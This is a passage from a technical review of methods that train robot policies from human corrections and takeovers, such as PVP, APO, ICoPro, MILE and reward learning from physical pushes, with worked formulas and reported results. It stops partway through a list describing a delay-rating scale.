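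The bound is too loose for choosing $L$. In its full form, with $\beta = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0$ and a $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ of only 0.05, the square root is at least 0.83, while the difference between the two policies that it limits can't exceed 1. Cai and colleagues found the best value of $L$ by experiment. In the MetaDrive simulator, success rose as $L$ went from 2 to 4 and then declined. With $L$ between 3 and 5, PPL did better after 10,000 steps than PVP did after 15,000.

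Human supervisors then trained cars in MetaDrive for 10,000 steps with each method.

| Method | Steps under human control | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% |
| PVP | 4,900 | 46% |
| IWR | 5,200 | 23% |
| HACO | 6,300 | 11% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 6,900 | 1% |

The PPL run took 12 minutes. PVP reached 85.7% after 40,000 steps in its own experiments, so the table is mainly evidence that PPL learns faster. In further tests, a trained network served as the supervisor and used the same rule for taking over under every method. PPL still led, so its advantage doesn't come only from showing people the predicted path. It also led on two simulated arm tasks, wiping a table (80%, compared with 58% for PVP) and fitting a nut (51%, compared with 35%).

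Tests of the method's individual parts, again with the network as supervisor, are good evidence for the weaker reading. The full method reached 81%. Training the policy to copy the person's action in the predicted states, without comparing it with the robot's, reached 36%, less than the 42% reached by ignoring the predicted states. The person's action is often the wrong one to copy a few steps later, but it is still better than the robot's. Comparisons without behaviour cloning reached 4%, which is consistent with the argument about ratios.

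All of these experiments ran in simulation, where the computer could predict future states by running the simulator ahead. For the car, a simple formula for vehicle motion worked almost as well, at 78%, but no equally simple formula describes a peg pressed against a rim. PPL stayed ahead of the other methods when the predicted states contained random errors of up to 25% in driving and wiping, but only up to 12.5% in the nut task.

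### Where a ranking is too weak

Liu and colleagues avoided log-probabilities in PACT because they make comparisons unstable for continuous movements. Suppose a policy draws its movements from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\nu$. The gap between the two log-probabilities is then

$$\log \pi(a^+) - \log \pi(a^-) = \frac{(a^- - \mu)^2 - (a^+ - \mu)^2}{2\nu^2}$$

If the preferred action is 0.5 from the mean and the rejected one is 1.0 away, the gap is 1.5 when $\nu$ is 0.5. As the policy becomes more certain and $\nu$ shrinks to 0.05, the gap grows to 150, even though the mean hasn't moved. PACT compares distances from the mean instead, much as OHP-RL compares distances from the policy's chosen action.

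Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy*, found a more basic weakness in using pairwise comparisons to train diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it into a short sequence of movements. On four simulated tasks, imitating the corrections gave an average success rate of 87.8%. Adding a pairwise comparison with the robot's rejected sequences lowered it to 69.1%. The drop was largest on the harder tasks, such as lifting an object with two arms, where success fell from 93.4% to 51.8%. They suggest that a comparison ranks two sequences but leaves nearly all other possible sequences unconstrained. This may also explain why comparisons worked so well for PPL's cars, which need only two numbers per action.

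Their remedy builds on *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025), which introduced the idea of using a correction to define a set of acceptable actions. The set contains every action close enough to the person's:

$$\lVert a - a^{\text{person}} \rVert \le \rho\, \lVert a^{\text{robot}} - a^{\text{person}} \rVert$$

The constant $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\rho$ is 0.4 and the person lifts by 0.5 when the robot had proposed pressing down by 0.5, any lift between 0.1 and 0.9 is acceptable. The policy trains on samples from this set that resemble its own current behaviour. The closer the rejected action is to the person's, the smaller the set and the more precisely the robot has to follow the person. Later corrections in similar states narrow the set further.

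This method averaged 91.8% with accurate corrections and 86.5% when Li and colleagues added random noise to them, while plain imitation fell to 71.1%. On a real arm pushing a T-shaped block into a slot, it succeeded in 35 of 40 difficult trials, compared with 23 for imitation on the same data. The method assumes that the set contains some good actions, though it may also include poor ones. This is a stronger assumption than a ranking implies, and if the person's action is far off, the set may contain nothing useful.

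### Good and bad actions without pairs

In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) label single actions as desirable or undesirable instead of using pairs. They argue that meaningful pairs are hard to collect because a robot can't undo one action and try another from the same position. They first named the method HAPO, then shortened this to APO for the conference version, *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization*.

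APO labels the last ten actions that the robot executed before each takeover as undesirable, and all others as desirable, including demonstrations, corrections and the robot's remaining steps. This resembles the window in Sirius, but APO pushes the policy away from the steps in the window instead of ignoring them. APO doesn't use the rejected proposals from the takeover itself.

For each action, training compares the new policy with the policy at the start of the round, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

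$$\rho(s,a) = \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

It then maximizes

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma(\rho - z) & \text{if the action is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma(z - \rho) & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

Here $z$ measures how far the whole policy has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are weights. The formula is adapted from KTO, a method for language models that draws on Kahneman and Tversky's work on how people judge gains and losses.

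Suppose the old policy presses the peg down with probability 0.7 and otherwise lifts it. If training halves the probability of pressing down, $\rho$ is −0.69 and $z$ is 0.26, so the undesirable term rises from 0.5 to 0.72. The term can't exceed 1, so the benefit of making an action less likely levels off.

The vision-language-action models that Xia and colleagues trained divide each movement into numbered steps and predict the numbers as if they were words. A prediction one step off therefore counts as wrong, even if the movement is nearly right. To account for this, the weights depend on the distance between the predicted and the recorded movement. A desirable action gets more weight if the model's prediction is still far from it, and an undesirable one gets more weight if the prediction is still close to it.

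The main tests used OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, on four simulated tasks. After training on 300 demonstrations, it succeeded 40.5% of the time on average. Each method then learned from 50 more episodes per task with human takeovers.

| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 40.5% |
| Imitating all the data | 39.0% |
| Sirius | 39.5% |
| Pairwise comparisons with artificial bad actions | 37.0% |
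| KTO | 43.5% |
| APO | 48.0% |

Neither imitation nor Sirius improved on the starting model. Xia and colleagues think this happened because demonstrations and takeover episodes don't match and nothing kept the model close to its original behavior. They also trained models on 20 episodes from altered versions of three tasks, mixed with 20 original demonstrations. Success on the original tasks fell from 39.3% to 30.7% with imitation but rose to 45.3% with APO.

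The poor result for pairwise comparisons is not a fair test of takeover data, because Xia and colleagues created the bad actions by adding random noise to the model's predictions. A takeover log can supply the actions the robot actually proposed. On a real insertion task, APO raised the success rate from 65% to 85%, but each rate comes from 20 trials, so the difference is only four successes.

### A margin on Q values

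A comparison between the two actions can also train the critic without fixing any value in advance. *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) does this with ICoPro, a method that learns from both corrections and an imperfect task reward. A person watches a recorded segment instead of taking over live, and may pick one moment and name a better action. This reverses what is known in a takeover, because the robot's action has a known outcome and the person's doesn't.

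For each correction, the critic minimizes

$$\max_a \left[Q(s,a) + m(a)\right] - Q(s, a^{\text{person}})$$

The margin $m(a)$ is 0 for the person's action and a constant $C$ for every other action. Suppose the person lifts, lifting has a value of 0.5, pressing down has a value of 0.6, and $C$ is 0.2. The loss is (0.6 + 0.2) − 0.5 = 0.3, and it reaches 0 once the value of lifting is at least 0.2 higher than that of every other action. This condition is stricter than the comparison in a takeover, which only involves the person's action and the robot's. The loss also requires a finite list of actions.

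The margin constrains only the difference between values, so the reward can still determine their overall level. Values of 0.7 and 0.5 satisfy the margin, and so do 70 and 50. PVP doesn't leave the level to the reward, because it trains the values toward fixed targets of +1 and −1.

In each round, ICoPro collects new data and corrections, then trains the critic on the margin loss alone until the actions it scores highest match most of the corrections. It then adds TD learning with the imperfect reward, which spreads the effect of the corrections to other states. During this phase, it also applies the margin loss to unlabelled states, using the action that a recent copy of the critic scores highest as the label. This keeps the new policy close to the previous one and reduces the number of human labels needed.

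Jiang and colleagues tested ICoPro mainly with simulated labellers, which corrected at most 1% of the steps. With the larger of two label budgets, ICoPro had the highest average score in six of seven Atari games and tied with behaviour cloning in the seventh. In the boxing game it scored 61.5, close to the labeller's 66.1, while reinforcement learning without corrections scored 2.0 and a version of HG-DAgger scored 25.0.

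A version of PVP scored 7.8 there, and in the other six games it did worse than reinforcement learning with no human labels. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to PVP's fixed values, which can't adapt to different reward scales. But PVP relies on live takeovers and much more frequent labels, so this set-up put it at a disadvantage.

The reward also helps compensate for some bad corrections. ICoPro still performed well when less than a quarter of the corrections were random, and when half were random it could do much better than the labeller. In a small study with real people, 500 corrections were enough to train a simulated car to overtake others at high speed. It crashed in 22% of episodes, compared with 41% for a policy that copied the same corrections.

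## Learning a reward function from what the correction changed

Ranking two actions in one state gives a robot little guidance about other states. If a person pushes the arm away from one laptop, the arm should also keep clear of the next one, even though nobody has corrected it there. Some methods therefore compare the robot's whole planned path with the corrected path. They infer a reward function that explains the difference, and the robot uses it to plan new paths.

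### From a push to a set of weights

Much of this work concerns people who push on the arm itself. A common controller lets the arm give way like a spring and pulls it back to its original path when the person lets go. In 2017, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, instead treated a push as evidence that the robot had the wrong objective. They write the reward of a path $\xi$ as a weighted sum of features:

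$$R(\xi;\theta) = \theta_1 \Phi_1(\xi) + \theta_2 \Phi_2(\xi) + \dots$$

Each feature $\Phi_i$ is a number that describes the path, such as its height above the table. The designers choose the features in advance, and the robot learns the weights $\theta$.

A push happens at one moment, but the comparison needs two whole paths. The computer therefore bends the planned path $\xi_R$ in the direction of the push:

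$$\xi_H = \xi_R + \mu A^{-1} U$$

Here $U$ is the push at the current step and 0 at all others, $\mu$ sets the size of the bend, and the matrix $A$ links neighbouring points so that the bend is smooth. The result, $\xi_H$, is an estimate of the path the person wanted. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that people tend to choose pushes that raise the reward without much effort. After some approximations, the most likely weights follow a simple rule:

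$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\left[\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\right]$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the change in the weights. If a feature's value is higher on the corrected path than on the original one, its weight goes up. The robot then replans with the new weights and finishes the same task.

Suppose the arm is carrying a mug past a cup, and the two features are height above the table and distance to the cup, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Both weights start at 0, and a fixed preference for short paths makes the arm move in a straight line. The planned path has a height of 0.8 and a distance of 0.5. A person pushes the arm down, which also brings it slightly closer to the cup, so the bent path has a height of 0.5 and a distance of 0.4. With $\alpha = 1$, the new weights are

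$$\theta_{\text{height}} = 0 + (0.5 - 0.8) = -0.3, \qquad \theta_{\text{distance}} = 0 + (0.4 - 0.5) = -0.1$$

The planned path now scores −0.29 and the corrected one −0.19, so the robot carries the mug lower for the rest of the trip. As in the comparisons between actions, the rule assumes only that the corrected path is better than the planned one. But the robot has also learned to prefer being near the cup, which the person probably didn't intend.

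Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on ten people with technical backgrounds. The participants had to teach a robot arm to keep the cup it was carrying upright, low or away from a laptop. With learning, people pushed less hard and for less time than with the spring-like controller, and the arm did the tasks better. Participants rated how well the robot understood them at 5.1 out of 7 with learning and 1.7 without it, but they did not find it more predictable. The test favoured the method because the robot already had the feature that needed correcting and only had to learn a single weight.

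In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) tested whether a robot needed to learn a reward function from corrections. In simulation, a robot that only adopted each corrected path needed more corrections than one that learned reward weights, because each correction changed the path only locally.

### Side effects and sequences

It is hard to push a seven-joint arm so that only one feature changes. Losey and colleagues tried updating only the weight of the feature that changed the most. In the example above, the weight on height would still drop to −0.3, but the weight on distance would stay at 0. They simulated a clumsy person who tended to pull the arm towards their own body. This person had to correct the robot at 3.56 time steps on average when only one weight changed at once, compared with 5.24 when every weight did.

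The results with 12 real people were mixed. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, changing one weight at a time made the final weights more accurate. When only the height was wrong, it protected the angle, which was already right, but the robot learned the height less accurately. Participants felt they had less to undo, though they didn't push for less time or with less force.

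Sometimes a correction has an unavoidable side effect, which the person repairs with the next correction. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, studied two arms carrying a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. A person could push only one arm at a time, so the first push moved one arm towards the correct side but squeezed or stretched the bag. The second push moved the other arm and restored the bag's shape. Taken alone, the first push suggests that the bag's shape doesn't matter. Similarly, lifting the peg at step 6 of the peg episode looks like a preference for keeping it out of the hole if the person's next actions are ignored.

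Li and colleagues score the whole sequence of $K$ corrections under each candidate set of weights:

$$D(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \eta^{K-i} R(\xi_i;\theta) - c \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert a_i \rVert^2$$

Here $\xi_i$ is the path after correction $i$, and $a_i$ is the push. The constant $\eta$ gives earlier paths less weight, and $c$ is the cost of effort. The likelihood of the sequence is then approximately

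$$P(\text{sequence} \mid \theta) \approx e^{D(\theta) - D^*(\theta)}$$

where $D^*(\theta)$ is the best score that any $K$ corrections could have achieved under those weights. Even someone who cares about the bag can't avoid deforming it briefly, so this doesn't count heavily against that objective. Suppose the objective that includes the bag's shape has a score of 4.0 and a best possible score of 4.1. Its likelihood is 0.90. An objective that ignores the shape might score 5.0, but if its best possible score is 6.5, its likelihood is only 0.22. Someone who didn't care about the shape would have used both pushes differently.

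Nine people each corrected two real robot arms in five trials, and a computer used the corrections to choose among three possible objectives. It chose the right one 82% of the time when it considered the sequence of corrections, 53% when it considered only the final path, and 31% when it treated each correction separately, which is about the same as guessing. In a simulation with a single robot, the final path was about as informative as the sequence because people could correct everything they wanted to. The advantage of considering the sequence therefore depends on how much one correction can fix.

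### When the robot lacks the relevant feature

Suppose height is the only feature in the robot's reward function, and a person twists the gripper to keep a cup upright. The twist also changes the height slightly, so the update rule changes the weight on height. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) found that this can make the arm oscillate as the weight moves back and forth.

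Their remedy is to estimate how well the known features explain a correction. It relies on the idea that people don't waste effort. The computer finds the smallest push $u^*$ that would have had the same effect on the known features, and compares it with the actual push $u$:

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is the cost of effort. Suppose $k$ is 7, $\lambda$ is 1 and the squared size of the push is 10. If a push of squared size 9 would have been enough, the confidence $\hat{\beta}$ is 3.5. If 2 would have been enough, the confidence drops to 0.44, which suggests the person was mostly trying to change something else.

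Bobu and colleagues collected corrections whose purpose they knew, and used them to convert $\hat{\beta}$ into a probability $p$ that the known features explain a correction. This probability scales the update:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\, p\left[\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\right]$$

With $p = 0.1$, the weight on height in the earlier example would change by 0.03 instead of 0.3.

In a study with 12 people, this method brought the robot's path closer to the desired one when the correction concerned a feature the robot lacked. When the robot had the right feature, there was no significant difference. Participants noticed less unintended learning, but they didn't think the robot completed the tasks better. The method stops the robot from learning something false, but it doesn't teach it to keep the cup upright.

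The robot can also be confidently wrong when features are correlated. Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the arm while keeping a cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for. Some of these demonstrations also stayed away from a laptop, and the robot inferred that the laptop was what mattered. Clumsiness causes the opposite error, since an inefficient push lowers $\hat{\beta}$ even if the robot has the right feature. This could be a serious problem with takeovers, because Teegavarapu and colleagues found that corrections during takeovers are often poor.

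### Correcting the scene instead of the robot

A robot needs a different kind of data to learn a missing feature. In Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), a person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong, such as above a laptop, to a place where it is weak. A neural network then learns a feature whose value falls along this path. But if a cup is beside the laptop, the same movement takes the arm away from both, so the path doesn't indicate which object mattered.

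*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) keeps the robot's motion fixed and lets the person change the scene. The arm repeats the same path while the person moves virtual objects until the path is acceptable. If moving a laptop makes the path acceptable, the arm's speed and posture can't be the explanation, because they haven't changed. The person can also change the objects themselves, for example by replacing an empty cup with a full one.

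Their method, FERRET, learns from both kinds of correction. In one test, the arm had to avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it. When trained on arm movements, every model learned to avoid the area around both objects. When trained on edits that moved the laptop, the version of FERRET that describes each object's position relative to the gripper learned approximately the right area. Two other versions, which use graph neural networks, marked too large an area. FERL couldn't link the feature to the laptop because its input contains too little information about the scene.

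In another test, the arm had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The graph models had almost no error when the cup was closed, while FERL couldn't distinguish the two cases. But this test used only arm movements, so it supports the graph models but not the edits.

Ngui and colleagues made all the edits themselves and haven't yet tested whether other people find this way of correcting a robot natural. People also can't use edits to express preferences about the motion itself, such as its speed. Edits are best used alongside ordinary corrections.

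### Learning from the steps before onset

Unlike the methods so far, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026, with Tesca Fitzgerald) learns from what the robot was doing before the correction as well as from what the person changed. It learns a value function $V$, which estimates how good a person considers a state to be, from pairs of states in which one should be better than the other. The function's inputs describe the robot's motion relative to a possible goal, including its distance from the goal and whether it is heading there.

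The data comes from an experiment also used in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026). In the experiment, 120 people each watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to put shapes into matching holes, and could grab the arm at any time. On some attempts, the experimenters made the arm aim slightly off target or at the wrong hole. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following preset plans. The participants made 3,585 corrections in all.

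Wang and colleagues had already found that, at the start of a correction, its timing helps to identify the person's goal. Combining timing with where the person grabbed the arm and which way they first moved it worked better than using either kind of information alone, except when the data included the latest corrections. By the end of a correction, timing added nothing, because people usually let go of the arm very close to the goal.

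For the newer study, Wang selected the 876 corrections that began within the first 90% of the planned motion, to leave enough data before and after each one started. There are two ways to build pairs from the period after the correction starts. One assumes that the corrected path has a higher average value than the rest of the robot's plan. The other divides both paths into 30 points and assumes that each corrected point is better than the matching planned one.

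Wang tested two hypotheses about the period before onset. In the "steadily worse" version, each state is worse than the one before it until the person steps in. In the "peak then drop" version, the value rises to a peak and then falls. The data doesn't show where the peak is, so the algorithm alternates between estimating the peak's position and updating the value function.

In the peg episode, the person takes over at step 6. The steadily worse hypothesis ranks each state above the next, from step 0 to step 6. Four of these six pairs are in the wrong order, because the arm was making good progress until it began to drift at step 4. If the ranking instead rises to a peak at step 4 and then falls, all six pairs are in the right order.

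Wang evaluated the value functions on goal inference and forecasting. In goal inference, the computer checks how well the pairs fit each of about 2,500 possible goals and converts the results to a probability distribution. The KL divergence measures how far that distribution is from a narrow one around the true goal, with 0 meaning a perfect match. In forecasting, a second network receives up to ten seconds of past values and predicts how long it will be until the person steps in.

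| Pairs used for training | Goal inference, KL divergence | Forecasting, average error |
|---|---|---|
| After onset, whole paths | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| After onset, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Before onset, steadily worse | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Before onset, peak then drop | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

These figures come from the runs Wang used to choose the final settings. Point-by-point comparisons were best for identifying goals, and the steadily worse hypothesis was best for forecasting takeovers. Comparing neighbouring states worked better than comparing every earlier state with every later one. Replacing the neural network with a weighted sum of features, the form of reward Bajcsy and colleagues used, raised the KL divergence to at least 1.57.

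Wang then combined two value functions, one trained on point-by-point pairs and the other on steadily worse pairs. The combination had the lowest KL divergence and the second-lowest forecasting error. It wasn't significantly different from the best single function on either test, but its advantage is that it does well on both. It also beat an adapted version of MILE, Korkmaz and Bıyık's model of takeovers, and did not perform significantly worse on people whose data was left out of training.

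Shuffling the past values increased the forecasting error for five of the six models, including the combination. The order of the values therefore contains information about when people step in. But all 876 recordings include a takeover, so the forecasts estimate only when a takeover will happen, not whether one will.

The steadily worse hypothesis could succeed even if people's opinion of the robot doesn't fall from the start. During training, the algorithm adjusts the value function until the pairs fit the true goal better than other goals, so it may learn whatever pattern best identifies the goal, whether or not that pattern matches people's judgements.

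Wang did not use the learned values to train a robot, so it is unknown whether they would improve its behaviour or reduce the need for corrections. Good forecasts don't guarantee either result. For example, in the peg episode, a value function that fits all the steadily worse pairs is highest at step 0, so a robot that maximized it over those states would stay at its starting position.

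## What it means that a person stepped in, or did not

Wang had to guess how a person's opinion of the robot changes before a correction, and different guesses produced different values. Every intervention label depends on a similar guess about human behavior. RLIF's penalty falls on the right action only if people react immediately to mistakes. PVP's +1 is accurate only if people act well once they take over. MILE (model-based intervention learning) expresses the guess as an explicit formula and fits it to the whole log, including the steps where nobody took over.

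### MILE's model of the operator

Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that stepping in takes effort, so people do it only when it seems worthwhile. The person has an action in mind, $a^{\text{person}}$, and an idea of what the robot will do next, which they call the mental model, $\hat{\pi}$. The probability of a takeover is

$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s, a^{\text{person}}) = \Phi\left(Q(s,a^{\text{person}}) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat{\pi}}\left[Q(s,a')\right] - c\right)$$

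The first two terms give the expected gain from stepping in, and $c$ is the effort. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and equals 0.5 at zero. Economists and psychologists call this a probit model.

Suppose the peg is against the rim. The person would lift it but expects the robot to press down, and lifting is worth 0.8 more than pressing. If taking over requires an effort of 0.5, the probability of a takeover is $\Phi(0.3)$, or 62%. If the effort is 1.5, perhaps because the controller is awkward to pick up, the probability drops to $\Phi(-0.7)$, or 24%. What the person expects the robot to do matters as much as what it would actually do. If the person thinks the robot is equally likely to lift or press, the expected gain from taking over halves to 0.4, and the probability of a takeover at an effort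 of 0.5 drops to 46%.

The formula seems to require Q values, but MILE has no critic and no task reward. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the person chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. The difference between two Q values is then the difference between two log-probabilities:

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,a') = \log \pi^{\text{person}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi^{\text{person}}(a' \mid s)$$

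A person who would lift 69% of the time and press down 31% of the time has a gap of $\log(0.69/0.31)$, or 0.8.

MILE trains two networks. One is the robot's new policy, $\pi_\theta$, which takes the place of $\pi^{\text{person}}$ in the formula, so learning to explain the takeovers also means learning how the person would act. The other represents the mental model, and the robot doesn't need it after training. For continuous movements, there are two losses:

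$$J_{\text{when}} = -\nu \log \hat{p} - (1-\nu)\log(1-\hat{p}), \qquad J_{\text{how}} = -\log \pi_\theta(a^{\text{person}} \mid s)$$

Here $\nu$ is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{p}$ is the predicted probability of a takeover. $J_{\text{when}}$ applies at every step and trains both networks. $J_{\text{how}}$ is an ordinary imitation loss on the corrective actions and trains only the policy. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the two losses equal weight.

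When nobody steps in, $J_{\text{when}}$ falls if the policy assigns more probability to what the person expected the robot to do. At such a step, a predicted takeover probability of 62% gives a loss of 0.96, and 24% gives 0.28, so a step without a takeover has less influence on training when stepping in is more burdensome. During a takeover, the same loss moves the policy away from the expected action. But training can also change the mental model, so a takeover may alter the network's estimate of what the person expected instead of the policy.

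Korkmaz and Bıyık also chose the effort $c$ by hand for each task. In their real-robot experiment, they set $c$ to 70 and widened the normal distribution to a standard deviation of 100, because the log-probabilities of continuous movements cover a much larger range. With these settings, a person would take over at about 24% of steps even if they expected the robot to behave perfectly, so $c$ is better understood as a tuning constant than as a measurement of anyone's effort.

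### How well MILE worked

The simulations covered a lunar lander and three arm tasks: opening a drawer, pressing a button and inserting a peg. All methods started from the same weak policy, without expert demonstrations. On the arm tasks, MILE learned from a single batch of 15 episodes, and Korkmaz and Bıyık gave HG-DAgger, RLIF, IWR and Sirius as many takeovers as MILE had. MILE did best at opening the drawer and pressing the button. It tied with RLIF on peg insertion and with the three imitation methods on the lander.

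In another test, each method retrained its policy after every episode for 20 episodes. By the tenth, MILE had matched the expert policy that supplied the corrections, and it went on to outperform that policy. Most of the other methods never got that far. When given demonstrations, the imitation methods became competitive with MILE on the drawer task, although they levelled off near the expert's success rate.

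These simulations strongly favour MILE because the simulated operator used MILE's own formula to decide when to step in. The operator's mental model was a network trained to copy 100 runs of the weak policy. MILE was therefore based on the correct theory of the operator and only had to learn the values in it, while the simulation's design made the competing methods' theories wrong.

The test on a real arm doesn't have this problem. A person supervised the arm as it tried to put an octagonal block through a matching hole in a box, for six rounds of three episodes. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds, or 12 episodes, while HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius barely improved on the initial policy. The comparison did not include RLIF. The initial policy had already been trained on 120 demonstrations, so MILE used the 12 episodes to refine an existing skill.

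Ten people then supervised the same task. MILE predicted their takeovers better than a plain neural network, and better than always predicting no takeover. People were in control roughly 30–40% of the time, so always predicting no takeover would be right at roughly 60–70% of steps. Most participants rated the training as adequately fast and effective, but they saw only policies trained with MILE, so their ratings don't show whether they would have preferred another method.

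### What silence is worth

The formula also shows how much to infer when a person watches and does nothing. Suppose that before looking at the log, we think the robot is equally likely to be making a mistake or doing fine, and that the gain from stepping in is 0.8 if it is making a mistake and 0 if it is doing fine. The table follows from MILE's formula and Bayes' rule.

| Effort $c$ | Takeover if the robot is making a mistake | Takeover if it is doing fine | Probability it is fine, given no takeover | Probability of a mistake, given a takeover |
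|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 31% | 64% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 24% | 7% | 55% | 78% |

When stepping in takes a lot of effort, as it does for an operator who wears a heavy headset and watches three robots, takeovers are rare. Each one is then better evidence of a mistake, but the absence of a takeover hardly changes the initial 50% estimate. Training on every step without a takeover as an example of good behaviour is riskiest in this situation. Pronovost and colleagues found that RLIF also performs poorly here.

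A long stretch without a takeover is weaker evidence that the robot is doing fine than its length suggests. MILE treats the person's decision at each step as independent, so at the higher effort, five steps without a takeover would multiply the odds that the robot is fine rather than making a mistake by 2.8. But a person who is checking their phone misses all five steps for the same reason.

Not stepping in also means more if the person had other ways to respond. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the choice of feedback as evidence in itself. If someone switches the robot off when they could have corrected it, that suggests stopping was more appropriate. By the same reasoning, a person who doesn't take over shows stronger approval if they could have paused the robot, spoken to it or nudged it than if they had only an emergency stop.

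### When people correct robots

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people step in when they should. The 60 participants did the same task used for Wang's value functions, watching an arm make 64 preset attempts to put shapes into holes. For half of them, 25% of the arm's plans would have succeeded, and for the other half, 75% would have.

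People missed fewer of the competent robot's mistakes, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and miss more. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the average rates above them.

| | Weak robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that would have succeeded | 25% | 75% |
| Failing plans that people let pass | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successful plans that people corrected | 2.0% | 9.8% |
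| Share of corrections that were unnecessary | under 1% | 23% |
| Share of uncorrected plans that would have failed | 26% | 1% |

Over whole attempts, takeovers track failure quite well, but what each one means depends on how competent the robot is. Nearly every correction of the weak robot was necessary, but a quarter of the plans that people let pass would have failed. With the competent robot, almost all the uncorrected plans were good, but nearly a quarter of the corrections were unnecessary. If the labels kept the same meaning as a robot improved from one level to the other, they would therefore become less accurate for takeovers and more accurate for when nobody stepped in.

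Wang and colleagues, by contrast, advise researchers to be more careful about treating a lack of correction as approval when the robot is competent. They report that 7.1% of uncorrected plans would have failed with the competent robot, compared with 4.1% with the weak one. These percentages don't fit the other figures. Each person with the weak robot saw 48 failing plans and let about five pass, along with nearly all of the 16 good ones, so about five of 21 uncorrected plans would have failed, or roughly 24%.

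When the arm took short, efficient paths, people also stepped in sooner with the competent robot, after 13.5 seconds on average compared with 14.3 for the weak one. By then, the competent robot had 14% of its planned path left and the weak one had less than 5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more from a good robot and object to its first mistake, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

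They also varied how legible the robot's motion was. Legible motion exaggerates the early part of the path so that an observer can guess the goal sooner, while illegible motion first heads towards the wrong holes. They found no evidence that legible motion led to earlier corrections or to fewer wrong ones, but with only ten people in each combination of competence and motion, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

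It is harder to explain why a person steps in at one particular moment. MILE's formula uses only the current state, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait to see whether the robot recovers. Teegavarapu and colleagues built that waiting into their own model, which compares the value of the current state with its value $k$ steps earlier:

$$P(\text{takeover}) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{stall}} & \text{if } V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k}) < \delta \\ p_{\text{other}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

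Here $V^*$ comes from a reference policy trained on the task, and $\delta$ is the least progress that keeps the person from taking over. An arm that hovers above the hole for three seconds would trigger this rule, although none of its movements was a mistake. It might not trigger a rule based on the latest action, such as the one behind RLIF's simulated operator.

This model is mostly useful for testing new methods, since few laboratories can do hundreds of runs with real supervisors. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning methods by final success and got the same order with simulated operators that used the progress rule as with real people. Simulated operators that judged single actions or stepped in at random matched the human ranking less closely. But the human ranking came from four people on two tasks, and the researchers had tuned $k$ and $\delta$ on human data, so the perfect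 match may not hold for other tasks.

They also found that people often corrected the robot towards a different solution from the one it finally learned, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. Both solutions worked, so a person can take over because they prefer one good plan to another.

### Late takeovers

Even a person who reacts to a single bad action needs time to notice it and move. Suppose an arm takes ten actions per second and makes a mistake at step 19. If the person reacted instantly, the takeover would begin at step 20 and RLIF would penalise step 19. If the person needs half a second, the takeover begins at step 25 and the penalty falls on step 24, five steps late, when the arm may already be correcting itself. TD learning can pass the penalty back to earlier steps, but with a discount factor of 0.9 only 59% of it reaches step 19, and steps 20 to 23 all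 receive more.

Studies of takeovers rarely measure this delay in seconds. Sirius relies on an estimate of about two seconds, or 20 steps at this speed, which came from observing one operator. The delay is also partly deliberate. In Wang and colleagues' study, people waited 0.8 to 1.2 seconds (8 to 12 steps) longer with the weak robot when its motion was efficient or legible. Shifting every label back by a fixed amount can't correct for a delay that varies with how the robot moves.

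In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) used HG-DAgger to train a simulated humanoid on datasets of equal size, collected from a programmed expert that stepped in after a small, medium or large accumulated error. When takeovers come later, more of the data consists of recoveries alone. The average reward was 4,165 with the small error, 3,714 with the medium and 3,343 with the large.

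Their remedy, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), asks the person how late each takeover was. The scale has four grades:

- 1: a minor mistake
- 2: a serious mistake that would cause a crash within ten steps
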